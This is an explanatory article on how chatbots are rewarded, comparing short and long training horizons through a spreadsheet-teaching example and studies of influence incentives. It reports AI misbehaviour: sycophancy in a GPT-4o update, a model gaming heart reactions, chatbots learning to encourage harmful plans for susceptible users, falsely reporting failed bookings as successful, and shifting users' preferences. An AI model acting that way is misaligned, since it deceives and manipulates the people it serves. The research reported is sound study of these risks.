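# Rewarding chatbots for long-term benefit: teaching, skill growth and healthy reliance

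## What a chatbot is rewarded for, and when

Rewarding a chatbot for long-term benefit means training it on what happens to its users in the days, weeks or months after a conversation. Much chatbot training relies instead on almost immediate judgements, such as a user's thumbs-up, a paid rater's preference for one reply over another, or a second model's score. These judgements come too early to show whether a pupil still understands the lesson next month, or whether a fault stays fixed. Later measurements could show that, but a chatbot can raise its scores on many of them by making people dependent on it or by changing what they want.

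### How reward changes a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge body of writing to continue text. Developers then adjust the model by reinforcement learning, which trains it on scores given to its own responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process. Developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and update the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating is the reward, the number that training is meant to raise. The updates change the model's policy, which is the probability of each possible next reply given the conversation so far.

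Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the sales for March. The chatbot could give only the formula, or it could first ask how the sheet stores its dates, because the right formula depends on that. It could also give the formula and explain in two sentences how it picks out the month, so that the owner could write the one for April. A rater who reads only these replies might give the bare formula 0.9, the explanation 0.7 and the question 0.3. The training update then makes the chatbot more likely to give bare formulas in similar conversations and less likely to ask clarifying questions. The rater never learns whether the sheet stores its dates as text, in which case the formula returns zero.

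The rater's score is a measurable proxy for what the developers care about, whether the shop owner got help. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy that Meta took from real users of its chatbot, the heart emoji they can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a model on a million labelled examples to predict the chance of a heart, and used the prediction as a reward alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. With the heaviest weight on hearts, live users gave 28% more of them. As that weight rose, helpfulness scores fell and the replies became bubblier. When the team pushed the training too far, the model closed conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracts hearts without helping the user.

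### Adding up rewards over time

A conversation has many replies, and the result may appear only at the end. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, therefore score a policy by a discounted sum of rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r_t \;\middle|\; s_1=s,\ a_t\sim\pi\right]$$

Here *s* is the starting point, such as the shop owner's first message, and *s*₁ is the state of the conversation at step 1. The policy is π, *a*ₜ is the reply it produces at step *t*, and *r*ₜ is the reward that follows. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Σ adds up the discounted rewards across the steps. 𝔼 averages over all the ways the conversation might go, since neither the replies nor the user's reactions are fixed in advance. *V* is the result, and training searches for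 the policy that makes it largest.

The horizon is how far ahead outcomes count. Developers can set it by cutting off the sum of rewards after a certain number of steps or by choosing the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. If a step is one day, a reward that arrives 30 days later keeps about 4% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 74% at γ = 0.99, so a small change in the factor greatly changes how much next month matters. The length of a step matters as well. Jiang and colleagues count steps in turns of conversation, so a month between two messages would discount later rewards no more than a minute would.

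Training also has to determine which earlier replies caused a later outcome, and how much each contributed. This problem is called credit assignment. Suppose the chatbot asks the shop owner about the dates, gives a formula, then corrects a misplaced bracket, and the owner confirms that the total is right. A reward of 1 arrives after the correction. At γ = 0.9, the correction earns 1, the formula 0.9 and the opening question 0.81. Discounting alone is a crude way to assign credit, because every reply before a success gets a share, including the pointless ones.

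Jiang and colleagues identify useful replies by averaging over many logged conversations. They compute the discounted total reward that followed each reply, train a second model to predict that total, and then train the chatbot using the prediction as an ordinary single-reply score. Kinds of replies that tend to come before success get high predictions, even if they look unremarkable at the time. The method outperformed the alternatives in six simulated negotiations between language models. Assigning credit is much harder over months of real use, because the credit for a shop owner's tidy accounts in June has to be divided among hundreds of replies, an evening class, a brother-in-law's help and everything else that happened in between.

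### The reply, the conversation and the account

Training on single replies uses a horizon of one step. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) describe the problem with this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Users usually want a direct answer, but a chatbot that lacks the necessary information may do better to ask for it, and it is hard for a rater to tell which is better without seeing how the user responds. They therefore have raters compare whole conversations, which extends the horizon to the end of the conversation. The shop owner's opening exchange about dates can then get credit for its part in the final success. Jiang and colleagues give a resolved support issue and a purchase as examples of outcomes at this horizon, and note that most widely used training tools still target single replies.

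Training a chatbot over whole conversations does not fix a flawed scoring model. In one experiment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot over whole simulated conversations, but the reward was still the average score of its replies. The chatbot exploited the scoring model in the same ways as one trained a single reply at a time, for instance by stacking up questions.

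An account covers a longer span than a conversation: it includes everything one user does with the product over weeks or months. Over this span, companies commonly track retention, which is whether a user keeps coming back. Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, measured the share of new users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call this measure challenging and expensive because the company must keep the same users on the same chatbot for all thirty days. They trained a scoring model on faster signs of interest, chiefly whether the user kept talking, and used it to pick the best of several candidate replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

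Meta chose hearts for similar reasons. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. They caution that retention can be much more difficult to model. Both companies took the reward from the conversation itself, but they valued it partly because it predicted what users would do later. Training on a short-term reward can therefore serve a long-term goal and have the same faults as that goal.

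### What developers could measure later

Four kinds of delayed outcome come up repeatedly in this debate:

- Return visits show that the user chose to come back, but not whether the last answer helped, failed, or left the user unable to manage alone.
- Later success at the task shows whether the formula still works or the complaint stayed settled, but not how much of the work the user could have done without help.
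- Unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the assistant, shows what the user has learned, but misses the value of help with jobs that nobody needs to learn.
- A judgement made in hindsight can take in consequences that the user could not have foreseen, but it comes from a person whom the chatbot may have changed in the meantime.

The same people can do well on one of these outcomes and poorly on another. In an experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game scored in discs, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assisted players averaged 27.3 of 64 discs in the assisted round, against 21.5 for the others. In later rounds without the assistant, they had no reliable advantage. Those who did better with help tended to do worse without it, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). A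 developer who rewarded only the assisted score would not have seen these later results.

### The dispute over longer horizons

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) calls current AI systems "fundamentally short-sighted collaborators", built to give instant and complete answers. If that is the problem, basing the reward on a longer period looks like the solution. The two sentences of explanation that slightly try the shop owner's patience in March help in April, and a reward can credit them for that help only if it counts what happens in April.

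Training over a longer span can also reward manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares teaching a complex concept with manipulating someone's preferences. If either takes a given number of steps, a system trained over a shorter span cannot carry it out during training, while a system trained over a longer span can discover both. Suppose the reward is return visits. An owner who learns to write spreadsheet formulas has one less reason to come back, while an owner who comes to believe that spreadsheets are beyond her will return every month. The longer span then rewards the wrong reply, the one that discouraged her, and the reward grows as the span lengthens.

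There are three main responses to this problem. Some people would reward chatbots for results over a longer period. They argue that much real help benefits users only later, and that training cannot favour help it never rewards. Others would keep the period short, arguing that a system has less incentive to shape a user's future if it is not rewarded for what happens then. A third group would change what developers measure, arguing that the choice between return visits and, say, unaided performance matters more than the number of weeks covered.

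### OpenAI's stated aims and the 2025 rollback

Companies are already making these choices. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and treats this as evidence of usefulness, which is open to dispute. Short sessions and frequent returns can go together, as when someone asks one question every morning, but the shop owner who learns to write her own formulas in a short session will make one fewer return visit.

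The post describes what OpenAI tracks, and does not state that return visits are part of the training reward. Return visits can still shape the model through OpenAI's choice of which version to release. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it gives a promising new version to a small number of users before launch and looks at their feedback and usage patterns. If it then releases the version that people come back to most, it has rewarded return visits once per release, even if training scored one reply at a time.

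On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later began rolling it back. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's test results had mostly looked good and trial users seemed to like the version, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that trial users were also more likely to come back to this version daily.

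In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the failure, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. By August it was reporting work on how it measures long-term, real-world usefulness, beyond whether a user liked the answer in the moment. This remedy changes both when OpenAI measures and what it measures. The April episode gives a reason to consider those changes separately, because a daily return rate covers a longer period than a thumbs-up but also favoured the version that OpenAI withdrew.

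Business targets also have time horizons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a set of goals that included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replaced user numbers with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main metric, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. This metric is expected future income, discounted for delay much as γ discounts a late reward. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report on Brockman's memo, adds that he described weekly active users as a proxy metric, one step short of revenue, and wanted most projects to have horizons of around six months. The memo sets a target for the business, not a reward for the model, but in it Brockman asks all employees to weigh revenue before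 they take a project forward.

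## The case for long horizons: real help often pays off late

Some researchers want to delay the reward for a chatbot's replies so that it counts later benefit to the user. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, fault current training for "alignment myopia", by which they mean that developers train on what users prefer in the moment and assume that these preferences reliably indicate what will benefit users over time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare chatbots with the mentors, coaches and therapists whom people trust with their long-term development. A caring mentor does not call every idea good, and people value a mentor's advice partly because it is sometimes unwelcome.

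### The argument and where people dispute it

The case rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the benefit of good help arrives late, days or months after the reply. How much does so is a question for experiments on what people can do alone after using an assistant.
2. Rewards on the single reply penalise the acts that produce this benefit, such as holding back an answer. Critics respond that a better score for the single reply could credit those acts, and work on training AI tutors bears on whether it can.
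3. Later outcomes reflect the benefit, so a reward can capture it there. The disputes over return visits, and over healthy reliance and dependence, concern which outcomes do this.
4. A system that never receives those outcomes in training will therefore supply too little of this help. Supporters of short horizons can accept that and still object, because the same outcomes may reward a system for changing what its users want.

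The conclusion also assumes that nothing else in training makes up the shortfall. A developer could instruct the chatbot to teach people who want to learn. Denton and colleagues consider one such method, Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, and object that developers using it still generally judge outputs in isolation. They could write a principle that the chatbot should explain its formulas, but they still wouldn't know whether a particular shop owner understood the explanation or remembered it in April.

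### Mentors and the assistance dilemma

Liu and four co-authors, who call current assistants short-sighted collaborators, begin with a mentor whose student asks for help with a coding problem. The mentor explains the solution step by step. The student keeps coming back with more problems, until the mentor realises that the student is learning only to rely on help. A good mentor would then change the type of help or how often they give it, and sometimes decline to help. Current assistants rarely do this, and will answer almost any question at once, however many similar ones the same person has asked.

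In the team's experiments, people became less persistent when they lost access to an assistant, and the team suggests two explanations. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder and asking again more tempting. People who never struggle through a problem may also not discover what they are capable of. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the team leaves open whether the effects build up over months of daily use. It also points out that some skills matter mainly because others build on them. A pupil can use a calculator for fractions, but will struggle to learn algebra without understanding how fractions work.

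Refusing to help is no solution either. According to *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a student with too little help struggles, and a student with too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work. The education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study in which tutors helped young children assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, an approach the researchers called "disastrous".

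The puzzle study counts against any fixed rule, including one that makes the chatbot always ask a question before it answers. A tutor has to find out how much help each learner needs at that moment. Much of that adjustment happens within a single session, so a reward for the whole conversation could capture it. Support fading, in which the tutor gradually withdraws help as the learner becomes able to work alone, takes longer to pay off. Macina and colleagues report that training on conversations about one problem at a time eliminated support fading from their AI tutor.

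### Performance during practice can mislead

Good teaching can also look worse than bad teaching while it is happening. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this. It distinguishes performance, which a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, from learning, the relatively permanent change that lets someone use a skill later and in new situations. In one experiment, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some finished all the problems on one shape before starting the next, while others did the problems in mixed order. The shape-by-shape group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed-order group solved more a week later.

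This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the horizon, because it measured the number of problems solved both times and the ranking of the two methods reversed within a week. If a developer rewarded an AI tutor for today's score, training would favour presenting one shape at a time, whereas it would favour mixing shapes if the reward were based on next week's score.

Learners' opinions are not a reliable guide to which method is better. Soderstrom and Bjork describe British postal workers who learned to type postcodes. Those who spread their practice over more days retained the skill better but were less satisfied with the training. They felt, correctly at that stage, that they were falling behind colleagues who practised longer each day. In a survey of undergraduates, 93% wrongly judged that concentrated study works better than spaced study.

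People can misjudge which study method taught them more, even after a test. In another experiment in the review, participants studied paintings and then had to identify the artists of new ones. They did better on artists whose work they had seen in mixed order, but most said afterwards that seeing paintings grouped by artist had helped more. A developer who waited a month before asking users how well the chatbot had taught them could still reward the worse method.

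### What ratings of single replies reward

Rewarding each reply on its own can undervalue a clarifying question, and Macina and colleagues argue that it also penalizes a tutor for withholding an answer. A UK classroom trial illustrates the difficulty. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, a model that drafted messages to students. One tutor said that students quite often became frustrated and lost interest, so she had to override the draft. In another common scene, a child had the right answer and did not want to discuss why it was right, so a rating at that moment would probably have been low.

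Students who had received LearnLM's help still did better on the first question of the next unit, answering it correctly 66.2% of the time (uncertainty range 61.1% to 71.2%), against 60.7% (55.8% to 65.4%) for students helped by a human tutor alone. The ranges overlap, and the comparison was with human teaching, not with a chatbot that gives answers. The trial shows that irritation and later success can occur together, but it does not establish that the irritating questions caused the success.

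Ordinary chatbot use provides similar, though limited, evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

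In about 50 instances, users came back after sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative. Many expressed regret, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." A thumbs-up on the draft would have come before that regret. Still, the ratings cover conversations with a risk of harm, and few of those conversations show whether harm followed. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, in which case some users would give the same approval a month later.

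Anderson and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether someone who sends mixed romantic signals is still interested. Each time, the chatbot replies that the person is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable, but over several weeks they can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rater who compares two replies has no reason to penalise the comforting one, because the harm comes from repetition.

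### When teaching overtakes giving the answer

An invented example shows how long a horizon has to be before teaching pays. Suppose the shop owner has one spreadsheet task a week. If the chatbot gives her the answer, the task takes her 10 minutes each week. If it teaches her, the task takes 30 minutes in each of the first two weeks and 3 minutes a week afterwards, without the chatbot. Over *T* weeks, where *T* is at least 2, the totals in minutes are:

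$$\text{answers: } 10T \qquad\qquad \text{teaching: } 30+30+3(T-2)=54+3T$$

After one week, the owner has spent 20 minutes less with answers than with teaching. After four weeks, the totals are 40 minutes with answers and 66 with teaching, so a developer who stopped counting after a month would still reward answers. After seven weeks, the totals are 70 and 75 minutes. Teaching takes less total time from week eight onwards, starting with 78 minutes against 80 for answers.

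A developer could instead count every future week but discount later ones. Teaching costs an extra 20 minutes in each of the first two weeks and saves 7 minutes in every week after that. With a weekly discount factor γ, teaching wins when the discounted savings exceed the discounted cost:

$$\frac{7\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}>20+20\gamma$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 7γ² > 20(1 − γ²), so γ must exceed √(20/27), or about 0.86. A daily factor of 0.99 compounds to about 0.93 over a week, which is high enough to favour teaching. With a daily factor of 0.9, the weekly factor is only about 0.48, which favours answers even though the sum includes every future week.

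These break-even points depend on the user. If half of all owners forget the lesson and go back to asking for answers from the third week, teaching doesn't save time on average until week 14. If the task comes up once a month and the owner remembers the method, the eighth task falls in the eighth month. Teaching never saves time on a task she does only once. A single horizon for all users would therefore be too short for some and make no difference for others, so the developer would need some idea of how often each task recurs.

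### The same ten weeks under other measures

The calculation so far has used the owner's time as the measure. The next step keeps the horizon at ten weeks and changes only what the developer counts. We assume that the lesson works and that the owner who receives answers does not learn the method from them.

| Measure over ten weeks | Giving answers | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes the owner spends | 100 | 84 |
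| Visits to the chatbot | 10 | 2 |
| Unaided test at the end | Fails | Passes |
| Weekly tasks completed, with the chatbot always at hand | 10 | 10 |

Giving answers beats teaching by five to one on return visits, and the gap widens over a longer horizon, reaching 52 visits to 2 after a year. Weekly success is nearly the same for both, because an owner who has learned nothing can still get the right total by asking. Teaching does better on a test taken without the chatbot, though such a test suits only skills the user has a reason to learn.

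Platforms have already tried to reward long-term value in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see. Denton and colleagues recount that platforms first optimised these systems for clicks, views and likes. They later turned to long-term value when they recognised that these signals often diverged from users' longer-term interests, but they mostly measured it by retention or sustained engagement, which dependence can also raise. The change often failed to reduce problems such as addiction and the weakening of human relationships, and sometimes made them worse.

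The case for long horizons therefore also depends on a suitable measure. It assumes that later outcomes reflect the benefit. This is true when the outcome measured is the owner's time or an unaided test of a skill she wants. It is not true of visits in this example, even though the benefit is just as real and the horizon just as long.

### Benefits other than skill

Many delayed benefits involve no new skill. The outcomes that Anderson and colleagues say training should count include less regret, progress towards goals, better self-control, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Each needs its own measure, and testing what people can do without the chatbot would miss most of them.

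Suppose the owner's sales total is wrong every month because her till exports dates as text. The chatbot can repair the formula each time, or it can help her change one setting on the till, which takes longer but ends the problem. The second option is good help even if she learns nothing about formulas. A developer can confirm that it worked only by checking whether the fault recurs after the next export. The lack of a complaint is weak evidence, since she may have given up or asked someone else.

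The benefit of a changed habit takes longer to show. If the owner leaves her receipts in a drawer until the tax deadline, a chatbot could sort them for her every January, or help her get into the habit of entering them every Friday. She might find the Friday routine tiresome at first, but its value depends on whether she is still doing it in the autumn and is glad of it.

Referral is the hardest kind of help to reward. A chatbot may help the owner most by sending her to an accountant, or help someone in distress most by encouraging them to talk to a friend or a doctor. Anderson and colleagues cite reported cases in which a chatbot kept an absorbing conversation going for days while the user's sleep and grip on reality deteriorated, even though the user needed to stop and turn to people offline. If a referral works, the benefit appears at the accountant's or doctor's office, and the chatbot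 company sees only that a user left. A developer who counts only later success inside the product will miss that benefit, however long the horizon.

In some services, though, the user has to come back for the help to work. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) concerns Ash, a mental-health chatbot that its authors deploy. They call returning a precondition for clinical benefit, and cite an association between greater use and larger improvements on the PHQ-9, a depression symptom questionnaire. The association does not show that use caused the improvement, since people who feel better may be more willing to continue. But a return visit can mean something different in a course of support than in a spreadsheet lesson.

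### Collecting later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users how things turned out, days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate chatbots, and train on them only where the measures had proved valid. The paper also describes ways to build longer-term training signals with different amounts of resources. The method that needs the fewest resources scores single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. A method that needs more trains a second model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part. The one that needs the most compares whole courses of conversation by how they ended, for instance in regret or in greater clarity.

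Single-reply rewards may not have to penalise good help if researchers can establish which replies lead to later benefit, because developers can then reward those replies without waiting for each user's result. Someone still has to collect later outcomes to identify those replies. It is hard to tell which replies led to a benefit months later, and Denton and colleagues point out that diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to run at scale. The evidence usually arrives after developers have built the model and rarely affects its training.

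Anderson and colleagues also expect objections about privacy and paternalism. Follow-up questions could become surveillance, and a chatbot that pushes back for the user's own good could impose its developer's values. They ask only for an optional mode in which users could overrule the chatbot or switch it off, and they concede that defaults and labels might still steer people. They would keep immediate preference as the reward for coding, summarising and finding information. Liu and colleagues don't leave coding out of long-term reward, since their mentor's student wants help with code.

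The spreadsheet task falls between these views because the owner may want a finished sheet or may want to learn. Anderson and colleagues would let her choose between a "concierge" that does the task, a "collaborator" that thinks it through with her and a "coach" that challenges her. The developer would learn from her choice which outcome to count, but that choice is also a preference in the moment. If she is in a hurry, she may choose the concierge every Monday, and after ten weeks she would have spent 16 minutes more than if she had taken the lessons at the start.

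## The case for short horizons: delay also rewards changing the user

The spreadsheet example assumed that the shop owner wants the same things in April as in March. Supporters of short horizons point out that what she wants may change, possibly because of the chatbot. A chatbot can raise next month's score by serving her better or by making her easier to please. If training scores only the current reply, the chatbot gets no reward for changing her in ways that raise next month's score.

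### A model of users who change

Carroll and colleagues, who compared teaching with manipulation, also gave this argument a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for the chance of each next state given the present state and action, and a function *R* that scores every step. That scoring function never changes. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, it can:

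$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

θ is the user's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user judges the system's actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the user could reach. Each state has its own scoring function, *R*_θ, so the same person can score the same reply differently today and next month. The rule *T* now gives the chance of the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, and both depend on what the system does.

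A developer must therefore decide which version of the user scores each step. If a product collects clicks or thumbs-up ratings as it goes along, the current version does. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare:

$$U_H=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\cdots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

*H* is the horizon in steps, and θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the user's cognitive states at successive steps. They argue that recommender systems using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to pursuing this objective.

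An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the user's preferences or beliefs develop differently from how they would have under a policy that does nothing. If even one maximising policy lets them develop as they would have under inaction, there is no incentive. The definition covers good changes as well as bad ones, so an objective that rewards a maths tutor for correcting a pupil's mistaken beliefs can also create an influence incentive.

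### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example concerns a user called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such material, so the first time he sees it he scores the system −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further helping +100. If doing nothing scores 0 while Bob is his old self, the total from influencing him at every one of *H* steps is:

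$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

| Horizon in steps | Leave Bob alone | Influence Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

With a horizon of one step, the optimal policy leaves Bob alone. With two steps, the options tie, so there is still no incentive to influence him. With more than two steps, every optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at the start.

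A discount factor can have the same effect as a cut-off. If the system discounts each future step by a factor γ, influencing Bob yields more reward when 100γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 100, that is, when γ is above 0.5. Teaching the shop owner yielded more reward only when the weekly factor was above about 0.86. If Bob's steps were also weeks, any factor high enough to favour the spreadsheet lesson would also favour converting Bob. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer cannot count on finding a horizon long enough for teaching and too short for manipulation.

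No policy satisfies both the original Bob and Bob the conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the conspiracy theorist would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so a developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the system has found a good or bad way to change the user.

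### When a long enough horizon makes influence optimal

Theorem 1 in the same paper generalises the example. It covers finite models that meet these conditions:

- The user has only two possible scoring functions, the original θ_a and the changed θ_b.
- The world is deterministic, so each action in a given state always has the same result.
- The user changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state that it can reach.
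- Once changed, the user never changes back.

The theorem compares average reward per step over an endless interaction:

$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{U_n}{n}$$

Here *U*ₙ is the real-time reward over the first *n* steps when the system follows policy π, starting from state *s* with the user in cognitive state θ.

Let *s*′ be the state just after the influence action, and let Π_a be the set of policies that never change the user. Suppose some policy π satisfies

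$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_b)-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_a}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_a)>\varepsilon$$

where ε is a positive margin. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon *H* is long enough. In words, if the changed user can be made to give a higher average score than the original user ever would, a system with a sufficiently long horizon does best by changing the user.

The system loses reward once, when it changes the user, and gains reward at every later step, so the total gain eventually exceeds any fixed loss, though this may take a long time. If changing a user loses 1,000 points of reward and the changed user then gives 2 points more per day, influence raises total reward only after 500 days. The theorem shows that reducing the system's reward for influencing users cannot protect them at every horizon, but it does not show that a horizon of one month is dangerous.

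The condition that the user never changes back is demanding. Even Bob doesn't meet it, because he returns to his old self if the system stops influencing him. Experiments on real people also give reason to doubt it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models told to argue for the theory raised belief in it substantially, but later corrections reversed the effect.

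Corrections weaken the incentive but don't necessarily remove it. Suppose a friend changes Bob's mind back after each +100, so the system has to convert him again at −100. The scores cancel, and the system gains nothing by influencing him. If the friend arrives one step later, each round scores −100, +100 and +100, so the system gains 100 per round by influencing him.

The same experiments show a weakness in the short-horizon remedy. Participants rated the models that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than the models that debunked it, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. At a horizon of one step, Bob is protected because the system loses 100 points on his first exposure. But people who are merely unsure may reward the misleading conversation immediately. Costello and colleagues found a partial remedy that doesn't depend on the horizon. Instructing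 a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

### How a short horizon can fail to stay short

A developer can set γ to 0 and still end up with a system that shapes its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by getting better at prediction, or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with unpredictable tastes. The paper calls such an incentive hidden when the learning method behaves as if it were absent. A learner that gets no credit for later effects on its audience normally cannot learn that driving readers away helps.

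Their experiments show how another layer of selection can reveal the incentive. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round, so a program trained to maximize only its current reward should never learn to cooperate. Simple learning methods did not learn to cooperate, as intended. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Some learners now cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier got higher rewards in later rounds and were copied.

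In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with population-based training changed readers' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it. They also changed the audience more for the same level of performance. To remove the incentive, the researchers rotated learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

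A company that releases whichever chatbot its trial users return to most can also favour a version that has changed those users, even if training scored one reply at a time. A policy of short horizons would therefore have to cover release decisions as well as training, and a company that stopped tracking returning users would lose a measure it uses to run its business.

### Training on users who are easy to exploit

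Bob and the news readers exist only in simple models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained actual chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or theft. Some users, described in their background notes as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, would reward the chatbot for encouraging it. The notes for other users described them as independent.

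When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The team also tried filtering out harmful conversations before training. In a travel-booking setting, the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped this lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

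Another setting included a short delay. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot's next message more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The team admits that this set-up is unrealistic, but as in Bob's case, what the chatbot says at one step changes how the user rates its next message.

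These results are limited evidence for short horizons, because the conversations lasted one or two turns and most of the harmful behaviour earned its reward immediately. When Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. They showed that a model can learn through training to identify a small group of exploitable users and treat them differently. A longer horizon would give the model more ways to exploit those users, but they did not show that happening.

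The chatbots in these experiments were small, and AI has advanced a great deal since. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studied similar settings and found that safety training can increase or reduce the harm, depending on how the researchers design the environment. For some tests, a judge model scored how strongly each user seemed to want validation, and Claude rewrote messages to make the users sound more decided.

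Experience with a deployed chatbot also supports the warning about user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common, and skipped it after early clarifying questions. The developers judged that a model trained directly on predictions of these signals could exploit them too easily, so they used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. A thumbs-up already has about the shortest horizon available, so a shorter one would not have helped.

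Newer models are also already capable of manipulative tactics. When *CogManip* (2026) instructed models to pursue goals such as prolonging a conversation or making the user more dependent, DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted towards emotional control. The study did not train the models to pursue these goals. But reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already sometimes produces, so a reward for return visits would not have to create such tactics from nothing.

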